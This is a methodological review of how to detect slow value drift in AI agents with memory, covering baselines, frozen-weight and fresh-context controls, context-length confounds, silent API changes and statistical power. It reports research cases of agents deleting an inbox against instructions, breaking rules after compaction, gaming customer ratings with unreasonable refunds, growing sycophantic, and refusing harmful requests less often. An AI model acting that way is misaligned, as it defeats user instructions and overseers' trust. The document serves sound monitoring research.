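# Detecting slow value drift in AI agents: baselines, control conditions and statistical power

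## What value drift is, and what else can look like it

Value drift is a lasting change, accumulated over an AI agent's history, in how it weighs competing considerations in the same situation. For example, an assistant might at first point out errors in a client's budget even when the client is in a hurry, but let most of them pass six months later. This could be drift, or the budgets may have become harder to read, the provider may have replaced the model behind the service, or the few cases someone checked may have been unrepresentative by chance. Slow drift is especially hard to distinguish from these alternatives because each step is smaller than the ordinary day-to-day variation in the agent's behavior.

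### How behaviour changes while the model stays the same

An agent consists of a language model, a harness and a stored memory. The language model is a neural network that reads a limited stretch of text, called its context, and continues it. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, called weights, which can then stay fixed for as long as the agent is in use. The harness is the software that supplies prompts and tools and determines what is stored in memory and what is retrieved. The memory makes one session depend on earlier ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an always-on agent by this dependence, whether or not the program runs continuously. For example, a coding assistant that keeps a repository's conventions in memory for weeks is an always-on agent.

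When an agent's history outgrows its context, the harness compresses it, usually by having a language model summarise it. Retrieval also changes as the memory store grows, because the same query returns different entries from a store of a thousand than from a store of ten. Many agents also rewrite their own notes, merging some entries and deleting others. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the AgingBench reliability benchmark, describes a loop in which the old memory and the latest session together produce the new memory, so errors can build on earlier errors. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a static document store, where a mistake stays within a single retrieval. It calls the distortion of facts through repeated summarising "semantic drift" and the entrenchment of poor routines "procedural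 drift". Either can contribute to a change in values, but neither is itself a change in values.

Accumulated memory can greatly change how an agent behaves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports an experiment with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The experimenters then put those strategies in its context and tested it on requests for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 percent without memory to 54.4 percent with it. The weights had not changed, so retraining was not the cause. The comparison does not show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any large amount of extra text about coding would have had the same effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design, in which the model stays fixed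 and only an external memory of past experience changes.

### Values as a pattern in conduct

The definition concerns what an agent does when considerations conflict, and leaves open what, if anything, the agent wants. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, also defined drift by behaviour in their study of "goal drift", an agent's tendency to move away from the goal set in its instructions. They placed agents in a simulated investment fund, told them for instance to minimise carbon emissions, and exposed them to emails and news stories that favoured profit. The drift score compares each pressured run with a baseline run without pressure. If the baseline agent puts 80 percent of its budget into companies that fit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60 percent, the score is 0.2.

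Value drift also requires such a baseline, but it doesn't require an explicit instruction for the agent to depart from. The score used by Arike and colleagues is poorly suited to slow drift in one respect, because it counts any movement towards the assigned goal as zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs. An agent that has not drifted will therefore get a positive average if its runs vary, since only random movements away from the goal count. This hardly matters for the large effects they were looking for, but detecting a change of a few points requires a signed measure, which counts movement in both directions.

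Related terms overlap with "value drift". Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studies changes in a model's stable tendencies, mainly those caused by altered weights. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) uses "value drift" for the difference between a simulated persona's position in its first two conversations and its position over the whole conversation history. Under strict scoring, the rates range from 1.9 percent of personas with GPT-4o to 6.4 percent with Gemma-4-E4B. These rates are low, but the whole history includes the first two conversations, so the comparison dilutes any late change. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes replies that depend less on the current message and more on past interactions. The user may find the system increasingly helpful as this happens, so user satisfaction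 may be a poor way to detect the change.

### Where the borders run

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched her OpenClaw agent delete her inbox. She had told it to suggest deletions but "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which compresses the agent's history, and her instruction was lost. On her account, the agent no longer had the instruction, so its change from careful to reckless behavior is not evidence that it gave her approval less weight.

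Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions. Seven models never broke a company rule while it was in full view, but after one compaction they broke it in 30 percent of episodes. One of them, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60 percent of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. Restoring the instruction is thus the natural test for forgetting. Another of Chen's results is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4 broke the rules in 59 percent of episodes after compaction, against 37 percent when nobody had ever stated a rule. Each figure rests on only 27 episodes, so the gap may be chance. Chen's explanation is that the summary drops the rule and also makes the pending task look normal. If that is right, the summary has made the agent more likely to take the forbidden action, and putting the rule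 back may hide that tendency without removing it.

Lost capability is hard to rule out because an agent that fails to notice something can act the same way as one that notices but doesn't care. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a computer-use agent that avoided phishing sites before self-training changed its weights and clicked on them afterwards. The experimenters describe a loss of risk awareness, which fits an agent that stopped recognising the sites, but it could also have recognised them and clicked anyway. A separate test that only asks the agent to label sites as safe or unsafe would help to distinguish the two. In agents with memory, the missing piece may be a single fact. Zhu and colleagues found that agents gave well-formed replies when their memory no longer held the figure in question. An assistant that doesn't mention a cost overrun because its notes have lost the original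 budget has a memory problem rather than value drift.

Agents with memory are supposed to learn about their tasks. If a user says that minor delays don't interest her and the agent stops reporting them, that is learning rather than drift, because the situation has changed. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) similarly distinguishes between users revising their beliefs because of new evidence and drifting because the model nudged them. The distinction can be less clear for agents. In one simulation in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a customer-service agent behaved stably until it granted an unreasonable refund somewhere between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. Its conduct deteriorated sharply at round 60, and it came to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The agent had real evidence that refunds please customers, but none that its employer wanted to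 please them with unreasonable refunds. This kind of change is best counted as drift, because the lesson about ratings displaced a consideration that still applied. The case also shows that accumulated experience can change behavior suddenly, although testing with ten queries every ten rounds gives only a rough idea of when.

Role-play is the last thing that can look like value drift. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, treat the familiar assistant as one of many characters that a language model can simulate, and they hold that it makes more sense to ascribe values to the character than to the network. A conversation can bring out a different character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures this shift along a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the usual assistant from other roles. Three models stayed near the assistant end in coding and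 writing conversations and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell along this direction, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. So the shift mostly follows the current prompt and need not outlast it. But if an agent's notes are full of intimate conversations and the harness loads them at the start of every session, the role returns each time. Since the notes are part of the agent and the shift outlasts any single conversation, this counts as value drift, even though deleting a page of notes might undo it.

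### An office agent over 200 sessions

In an invented example, an office agent runs for 200 sessions, drafting reports and keeping notes on how its user likes things done. The experimenters are studying one trade-off, whether the agent tells the user an unwelcome fact or just finishes the task. At scheduled checkpoints, they give it a probe battery, a fixed set of 50 test scenarios, and collect 4 answers to each. At the start, 160 of the 200 answers (80 percent) state the fact. Before the run, the experimenters also set the smallest drift of interest, the least change that would matter to them, at 5 percentage points.

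Two studies make a slow decline in the office agent plausible, but neither shows one, because both compare conditions rather than follow an agent through time. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested five models on personal advice with and without that material. A stored user profile was associated with more agreeable advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro (up 45 percent), Claude Sonnet 4 (33 percent) and GPT 4.1 Mini (16 percent), but GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems increase undue agreement with users more than plain chat history does, and that much of the increase comes from the step that extracts memories.

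Suppose the last checkpoint yields 75 percent. The drop of 5 points is a sum:

*observed change = drift + change of situation + context-length effect + change in model service or judge + differences between runs + sampling noise*

- Drift is the lasting change in the agent's own trade-offs, the quantity the experiment is for.
- A change of situation means that later tasks, facts or requests differ from earlier ones, so that even an unchanged agent would act differently.
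- The context-length effect comes from the sheer amount of text in front of the question, whatever that text says.
- A change in the model service or the judge happens outside the agent's history: the provider alters the model or its servers, or the model or person scoring the answers starts to score differently.
- Differences between runs arise because two agents with an identical set-up go through different histories and end up in different places.
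- Sampling noise arises because a language model picks its words partly at random and so answers the same question differently on different occasions.

Adding the terms is a simplification, because they can interact. A long context might make an agent more responsive to a flattering note in its memory. A single before-and-after figure is weak evidence of drift, because several of the unwanted terms in the equation can be about as large as the drift itself. Jain and colleagues found Llama 4 Scout 15 percent more agreeable after synthetic conversations with no real user. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's readings differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, and that two samples from the same model on the same server typically differed by about 3 points too.

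### How much chance alone can do

If the experimenters gave the unchanged office agent the whole battery again an hour later, they would probably not count exactly 160 candid answers, but might count 155 or 166. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance variation. For a share *p* among *n* independent answers, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. It is called a 95 percent interval because intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions.

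The formula assumes independent answers, and Miller warns that repeated answers to one question are not independent. If the agent always gave the same answer all four times, 200 answers would carry only as much information as 50, and the standard error would be 5.7 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise caused by randomness in the answers from noise caused by the choice of questions. Much of this problem disappears when the experimenters measure a change on the same 50 scenarios, because differences in how awkward the scenarios are cancel when one checkpoint's result is subtracted from another's. Randomness in the answers then contributes at most about 2.8 points to the standard error at the first checkpoint.

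Both checkpoints are noisy, however, and the standard error of their difference is √(2.8² + 2.8²), about 4.0 points. The observed drop of 5 points therefore has an interval from a drop of 12.8 points to a rise of 2.8. The result is compatible with both no change and a decline more than twice the smallest drift of interest.

The experimenters need a threshold for announcing drift. The false-alarm rate is the share of stable agents for which they would announce drift anyway. To keep it at the customary 5 percent, they must set the threshold at 7.8 points, which is 1.96 times 4.0. Power is the probability of detecting a drift of a stated size if it exists. If the office agent really has declined by 5 points, a drift the designers had declared important, repeated experiments would give results scattered around 5, and only about 24 percent of them would pass the threshold.

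Experimenters commonly aim for 80 percent power, which requires a true change of 2.8 standard errors (unrelated to the 2.8 points above). For the office agent, that is 11 points. Kaplan applies the same rule to a battery of 30 questions in six wordings each. The battery can detect a drift of about 3 points in a model that gives the desired answer 95 percent of the time. Answers vary more in models that give it 85 or 63 percent of the time, so the battery can detect only drifts of 6.5 to 11 points in them. To detect 5 points, the office experimenters would need roughly 1,000 answers per checkpoint, five times what they have. The extra answers would reduce only sampling noise. If the provider changed the model in session 120, the experimenters could measure the effect precisely and still mistake it for drift.

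## Frozen-weight and fresh-context controls

The office agent's 5-point drop in candid answers has several possible causes, and experimenters can rule some of them out by holding them constant. A frozen-weight control keeps the model's parameters the same throughout the experiment. A fresh-context control is the same model and harness, started with an empty memory and tested on the same day as the long-running agent. A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's memory and settings, usually from day one, that experimenters can reload later.

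| Control | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen weights | The model's parameters, for the whole run | Did the change come from memory, context or harness, and not from retraining? |
| Fresh context | Model, prompts, tools and date of testing | What would the agent do today without its history? |
| Day-one snapshot | Whatever part of the early state the experimenters restore | Does removing later additions undo the change? |

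### What the controls can locate

If retraining has been ruled out, and provided the model really is the same, the change must lie in the stored memory, the text in the context or the harness. Experimenters can narrow this down by checking that nobody edited the harness. *KYA* (2026), which describes a monitoring layer for autonomous systems, checks this with a hash, a short code computed from the exact content of a file. The hash covers 18 settings, including the model, the tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). A one-line edit to the system prompt changes the hash, although it may leave no trace in an ordinary activity log. But a matching hash shows only that the agent still requests the same model. The method does not cover changes on the provider's side, in the tools' environment or in the documents the agent retrieves.

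In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code complained for about six weeks that its work had got worse. The weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. On March 26, it began to clear old thinking from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) singles out this bug. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to be less verbose, which hurt code quality, and withdrew the instruction four days later. Each change reached different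 users at different times. Anthropic reports that the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and that its own tests did not initially reproduce them.

A fresh-context control would have caught two of the three changes, because a lower reasoning effort or a new instruction affects a fresh agent as well as an old one. Suppose the office agent gave 80 percent candid answers on day one and 75 percent at session 200, and a fresh agent gives 76 percent on the same afternoon. The fresh agent shows about 4 of the 5 lost points without any history, so the 200 sessions probably did not cause them. If the fresh agent still gives 80 percent, history becomes the leading explanation.

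Neither reading is well supported after one checkpoint, since the difference between the two agents again has a standard error of about 4.0 points. Subtracting each agent's day-one score as well raises the standard error to 5.7 points, because the two agents were identical on day one and the subtraction only adds noise. If the scores of ten fresh controls stay level over the course of the run, their 2,000 answers can be pooled. Comparing the old agent with their average then lowers the standard error to about 3.0 points.

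The bug that cleared old thinking is harder to catch, because a fresh agent has no old thinking to lose. The fresh agent's score would have stayed steady while the long-running agent's fell, and the gap would have looked like an effect of the long history. The experimenters can save the office agent's full state at session 100 and test a copy of it again at session 200. The copy's history is long but no longer growing, so if its answers change, the cause is either outside the agent or chance.

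### Silent changes in hosted models

Many agents use a hosted model, which means they send text to a provider's servers through an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Experimenters can request a dated version of the model, which is called pinning, but they cannot see what the servers run.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and requested one token (a word or part of a word) and the log probabilities of the top candidates, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one. Because these numbers fluctuate even when nothing has changed, the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard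 deviations above its recent mean and also large in absolute terms.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Evidently, a service can change even when the model's public weights are fixed. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked about suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

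The rate works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If the office agent ran one session a day on such an endpoint, the chance of at least one change during its 200 sessions would be about 38 percent, assuming changes arrive independently. Some endpoints changed several times, so the figure for an endpoint picked at random is probably lower. Many of these changes may also have no effect on candour. In laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of additional training, but it can't distinguish a new model from new server software. *You've Changed* (2025), which detects silent updates from generated text, can likewise show that the model changed but not why an application started to behave differently. An alarm during the office agent's run would therefore give the experimenters a date to investigate, but they would still need the fresh control to see whether candour changed.

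Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to do without them. It relies on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The model gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and at temperature *T* the probability of choosing it is

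*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose two tokens are tied for the top score and the temperature is 0.01. Each appears half the time. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.05, that token appears 99.3 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the same change would only move it from 50 to 51 percent. Prompts that produce a near-tie are therefore very sensitive to small model changes at low temperature. The researchers find them by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They tried the method on 131 endpoints, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier methods that use only output text. Their theory also implies that without a tie, a small change in the model almost never affects the output at low temperature. If the office agent repeats its day-one answers word for word, that is therefore only weak evidence that the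 model behind it is the same.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the meaning of short replies to a fixed set of prompts, using 800 requests per reading. In controlled tests with hourly readings, it detected a new model, a new version, different server software and lower numerical precision at the next reading, but took 18 readings to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The team also monitored several companies that served the same open-weight model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct, in November 2025. The service run by Moonshot, which created the model, was stable throughout, while nearly every reading at DeepInfra registered as a change. In December the monitor flagged a change at a third company, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.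 Moving an agent to another host during a study may therefore change its behavior even if the model's name stays the same.

Faults can also affect only some requests. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a similar fault made the office agent 30 points less candid on 16 percent of requests, its average would fall by 4.8 points, about the smallest drift of interest, even though most of its answers would be normal. Altered prompts are another risk. The same researchers mention three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X.

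A dishonest provider would be harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that secretly mix in a cheaper model or recognise benchmark questions and treat them differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could spot specially constructed queries and send only those to the model it advertises. A provider could easily spot a probe battery that repeats the same 50 scenarios, but routine maintenance is probably a bigger threat to most drift experiments than deliberate evasion.

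### Why temperature 0 doesn't freeze the answers

At temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest score at every step. This removes the random choice, but the scores themselves can vary slightly. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), following work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server may compute the same result every time for a given batch, but that the same request may land in a different batch each time.

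*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Once a different token is chosen, the rest of the answer continues from different text. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of 8 identical prompts, the answer first differed from the solo run at token 58. Batches of 32 and 128 identical prompts reproduced the solo answer, as did a mixed batch of 128. Because the test used only one prompt, it doesn't show how often answers diverge. Fixing the random seed, the usual remedy for irreproducible results, does not guarantee the same answer. As *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, the seed governs the random choice between tokens, which temperature 0 has already removed.

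A changed answer at temperature 0 therefore doesn't prove that the office agent has changed. Repeating questions at temperature 0 also adds little information, because the four answers to each scenario are nearly always the same. To estimate the rate of candid answers, it is usually better to sample at the temperature the agent uses at work. The answers will vary visibly, but collecting more of them can reduce the noise in the estimate.

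### Keeping the comparison fair

The most complete remedy is to download an open-weight model and run it locally, with the same files, software and hardware from the first session to the last, so that no provider can change the model. Experimenters who also want identical output every time can use batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but these are somewhat slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative called LLM-42, which generates text in the normal way, verifies it and rolls back where necessary, so that most of the extra computation is for requests that need exact repetition. Exact repetition helps to check that a saved agent has loaded correctly, but it isn't needed to measure drift.

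The model of interest may be hosted rather than local. In that case, experimenters should pin the version, record the time of every request, and interleave the conditions in random order. Suppose the office agent has fallen to 75 percent, while a fresh agent would still give 80. Halfway through the checkpoint, the provider switches to a model that is 6 points less candid. If the experimenters test the old agent before the switch and the fresh one after it, they will see about 75 against 74 percent and miss the drift. If they shuffle the requests, the switch lowers both agents' scores by about 3 points and leaves the 5-point difference roughly intact. Shuffling also prevents one condition from always running when the servers are busy.

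Researchers have to repeat the fresh control at every checkpoint, because a baseline from day one can't show when the service changed. If the provider replaces the model in session 120, fresh controls at sessions 100 and 140 would place the change between those sessions. But the weights are then no longer frozen, and the fresh control can't fully correct for that. From session 120 onward, a new model is reading the old model's notes, and the gap between the long-running and fresh agents shows how that history affects the new model. The same notes may have affected the old model differently, so the two periods need separate analyses.

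### Whether the change can be undone

When experimenters restore an agent to an earlier state to test whether drift is reversible, the result depends heavily on which parts they restore. The ratchet experiment, which used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, restored only the prompt. The agent began with a self-description that told it to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. The experimenters replaced this with one that asked for short, decisive answers with few caveats. They then filled the agent's memory using five messages that pushed the same way, for example by telling it to remember that the team valued speed over completeness. Finally, they restored the original description but kept the memory.

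The four conditions were the original description (the control), the edited description alone, the edited description with memory, and the reverted description with memory. Each agent faced five workplace decisions: an urgent software patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vague clause in a vendor's contract, and a barely tested repair to a live system. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive, low-caveat style. The control averaged 2.0 and the reverted agent averaged 5.4, although both had the same visible description.

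The experiment summarises this as a hysteresis ratio, the share of the shift that remains after the reversal:

*H* = (reverted − control) / (edited with memory − control) = 0.68

The remaining shift of 3.4 points is 0.68 of the full shift, so the full shift is 5.0 points and the edited agent with memory scored 7.0, the top of the scale. If the scale was too short to capture the whole shift, the ratio overstates the fraction that remained.

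The result is good evidence that an agent's behavior can stay largely changed after its prompt is restored if its memory is kept. It is weaker evidence of value drift, because the memory contained explicit requests for speed and fewer caveats, and an agent that follows them may be respecting its user's wishes. The experiment also lacked a control agent that kept the careful description throughout and received the same five messages. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect, and the memory would account for the whole change. The exact ratio is also uncertain because the experiment used only one model and five tasks.

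A follow-up pilot in April 2026 applied the same four conditions to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three repetitions. It replaced the judge with two measures of distance from the control's answers, one for wording and one for meaning. After the reversal, 78 percent of the distance in meaning remained for GPT-4o mini and 80 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. This doesn't replicate the earlier result, because the memory was now a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. The reverted agent was the original agent plus these 50 items, so it had no record of the edited period that could have influenced it. The pilot also doesn't show how far apart two answers from an unchanged agent would be, because it compared each control answer with itself, which gives a distance of zero.

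The plan for a larger factorial experiment, with 2,700 answers from three models, adds an agent whose description the experimenters revert and whose memory they clear. The plan notes that a hosted model keeps nothing between calls, so this agent receives exactly the same input as the control, and its drift is zero by construction, apart from noise. Such a control estimates noise and cannot be evidence of recovery. If the experimenters did this with the office agent and got 77 percent instead of 80, the gap could reflect sampling error or the provider's service, but it would not show whether drift can be undone. The plan also proposes to divide the reverted agent's drift by that of the cleared agent. With a divisor close to zero, even a trivial effect would produce a very large ratio, so it would be safer to report the difference between the two.

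Testing for reversibility is useful only when something could survive the restoration. *CrystalMem* (2026), a study of agents with varying memory budgets, cut the memory store to a quarter of its size and then restored the full budget. Because the agent might not recover what it had lost, the study measured the residual deficit, which is the starting capability minus the capability after restoration. The same subtraction works for values. If the office agent starts at 80 percent, falls to 75, and returns to 78 after the experimenters delete the last hundred sessions' notes, the residual deficit is 2 points. The remaining older notes could explain that deficit, but with 200 answers per test, chance could easily explain it too.

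### A fresh agent has its own manner

Researchers who use a fresh agent as the reference assume that an empty memory is neutral. Krishnan compared two customer-support agents with the same model, system prompt and tools, one with persistent memory and one without, in two experiments of three paired sessions each. One experiment used synthetic support tickets and the other used tickets from the Bitext collection. The agent with memory was 3.7 to 4.9 times as efficient in its use of tools per ticket, and its advantage grew over the session. But when a judge compared the two agents' answers to the same test questions, the memoryless agent won 74.5 to 80.7 percent of the decisive comparisons, a difference that scoring each answer separately had missed.

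Krishnan's explanation is "New Guy Syndrome," in which an agent without memory stays apologetic and over-accommodating, like a new employee who makes up for missing context with extra politeness. The judge preferred this agent's tone and friendliness. If this explanation is right, part of the difference between the two agents is that the old one has lost its newcomer's manner, so the fresh agent isn't a neutral version of it. The evidence is thin because the percentages leave out ties and each experiment had only three pairs of sessions. If the two agents were equally good, one of them would still win all three pairs a quarter of the time. The judge's preference for politeness may also explain part of the result.

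A fresh office agent might be less candid because extra politeness makes it soften bad news, or more candid because extra caution makes it mention every possible problem. The experimenters can therefore add an early checkpoint, say at session 10, when the agent has had time to settle in. If its candour falls from 80 to 75 percent by then and stays there until session 200, the final comparison with a fresh agent will show the same 5-point difference as a steady decline would, even though the agent changed only in its first few sessions rather than drifting slowly.

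## Context length as a cause of apparent drift

By session 200, the office agent has a longer history than on day one and reads more text before it answers. If its harness loads 4,000 tokens at the start and 60,000 at the end, the 5-point drop in candid answers could come from what has happened to the agent or from the length of its context. A fresh-context control can't separate these two causes, because a fresh agent has neither the history nor the long context.

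### Why age and length rise together

Each step an agent takes adds text to its context, including its reasoning, tool output and any error messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how this material fills the available context. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) gives the example of an agent steering a robot arm, where every tool call adds its result and every observation adds an image. By the time the arm nears an obstacle, the context holds tens of thousands of tokens, and the rule about the obstacle is near the beginning.

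Stored instructions also accumulate. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports a test in which five models had to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules at once. With 80 rules, no model produced an essay that obeyed them all. This is a strict criterion, since a model that obeys each rule 97 percent of the time would obey all 80 in only about 9 percent of essays, if its lapses are independent. Still, an office agent that has stored 80 user preferences may break some of them even if its values have not changed.

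Harnesses can make context length less dependent on an agent's age by compacting the history, keeping only recent steps in full, or handing subtasks to agents with fresh contexts. Context length then rises and falls as the agent ages. If the office agent's candour recovers after each compaction and declines as the context refills, length is a likely cause. This pattern is only a rough guide, because compaction also removes content, as it did when Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction.

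### What length does to ability

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether long contexts hurt performance even when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. In a separate test, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy in answering was 24.2 percent lower than on the short versions.

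Distraction by the filler doesn't fully explain the loss. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers masked the filler so that the model processed only the evidence and the question, with a gap in position between them. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list fell from 97 to 47 percent. Larger commercial models mostly lost less. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no mistakes on the sums with up to 30,000 tokens of blank space, and Gemini's score on one set of maths problems rose.

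Results for newer models also vary. In *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 drew correct inferences only about half the time when the facts lay in the middle of the context, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 remained stable. GPT-5-mini tended to decline to answer when the facts lay deep in the context. If the office agent did that, a judge might score it as withholding bad news. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a drop in web agents' success rate from 40–50 percent to under 10 percent when the same task came after a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of the task or got stuck in loops.

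Shortening an agent's history is a poor way to test for a length effect. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, gave nine mostly older models the same tasks with a full history, with a shortened one, and with all the instructions in a single prompt. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster with the shortened history. Mittal concludes that the number of dependent steps, not context length, drives the decline. But the shortened history also lacked some of the agent's earlier working, so the comparison changed both length and content.

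### Instructions and refusals in long contexts

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models a debugging task and eight formatting rules. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of trials at turn 5, 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25, but included a required incident number every time. Compliance with most of the other prohibitions stayed high, and Qwen 3.5 often left out a required closing tag even at turn 5, so the pattern is less general than Gamage's inference that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. Mistral could also see its earlier replies, so each one that included the incident number or used bullet points was an example to copy.

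Gamage also added about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions to the context, and in a control condition replaced them with slightly longer neutral descriptions. In the only two models tested with this control, the content of the descriptions accounted for 62 to 100 percent of the additional violations, and their length for the rest. This split is very uncertain because the violation rate rose by only 13 percentage points in one model and 7 in the other. With about 180 trials per condition, an increase of 7 points is less than twice the standard error.

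Refusal rates can rise or fall as context grows. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful and harmless agent tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5 to 40 percent, and GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, or to half its starting rate according to the results section. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even the harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had halved. The changes in refusal may therefore have little to do with the models' attitude to harm.

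The office experimenters can adapt the idea of harmless tasks by adding scenarios in which the fact is good news. If the agent leaves out good news as often as bad, it is probably overlooking facts rather than sparing the user's feelings.

A change during a long conversation may also be unrelated to the conversation's length. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), pressure from the user lowered adherence to the original constraints compared with neutral conversations, by about the same amount whether or not the analysis adjusted for token count. In *AMEL* (2026), a model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts biased its later ones, but 50 earlier verdicts had no more effect than 5. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that long coding sessions changed models' tone and stated preferences within the first tenth of the session, after which the change shrank slightly. Unrelated coding sessions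 also had this effect, but text without content did not.

A longer context can also make an agent look better. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) finds that models assigned a persona gradually return to their usual manner over long dialogues and give safer answers as they do.

### Arike and colleagues' separating experiment

Arike and colleagues also tested which feature of a long history causes goal drift. In this version of their investment-fund simulation, the agent's main goal was to minimise emissions, but its instructions told it to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion. It then had to notice that the fund had reached the target and switch to minimising emissions. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 steps of one quarter each, or about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens, and the researchers scored the next 10 steps. The baseline agent started with no shares and only the system prompt in its context.

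The researchers used 20 random seeds for each condition and its baseline. They calculated one drift score for investment decisions and another for failure to sell high-emission shares left over from the profit phase. Longer profit phases generally led to more drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its investment decisions in any of 240 runs. All 20 runs of a condition continued the same recorded profit phase, so variation across seeds doesn't show how much the result depends on that particular history.

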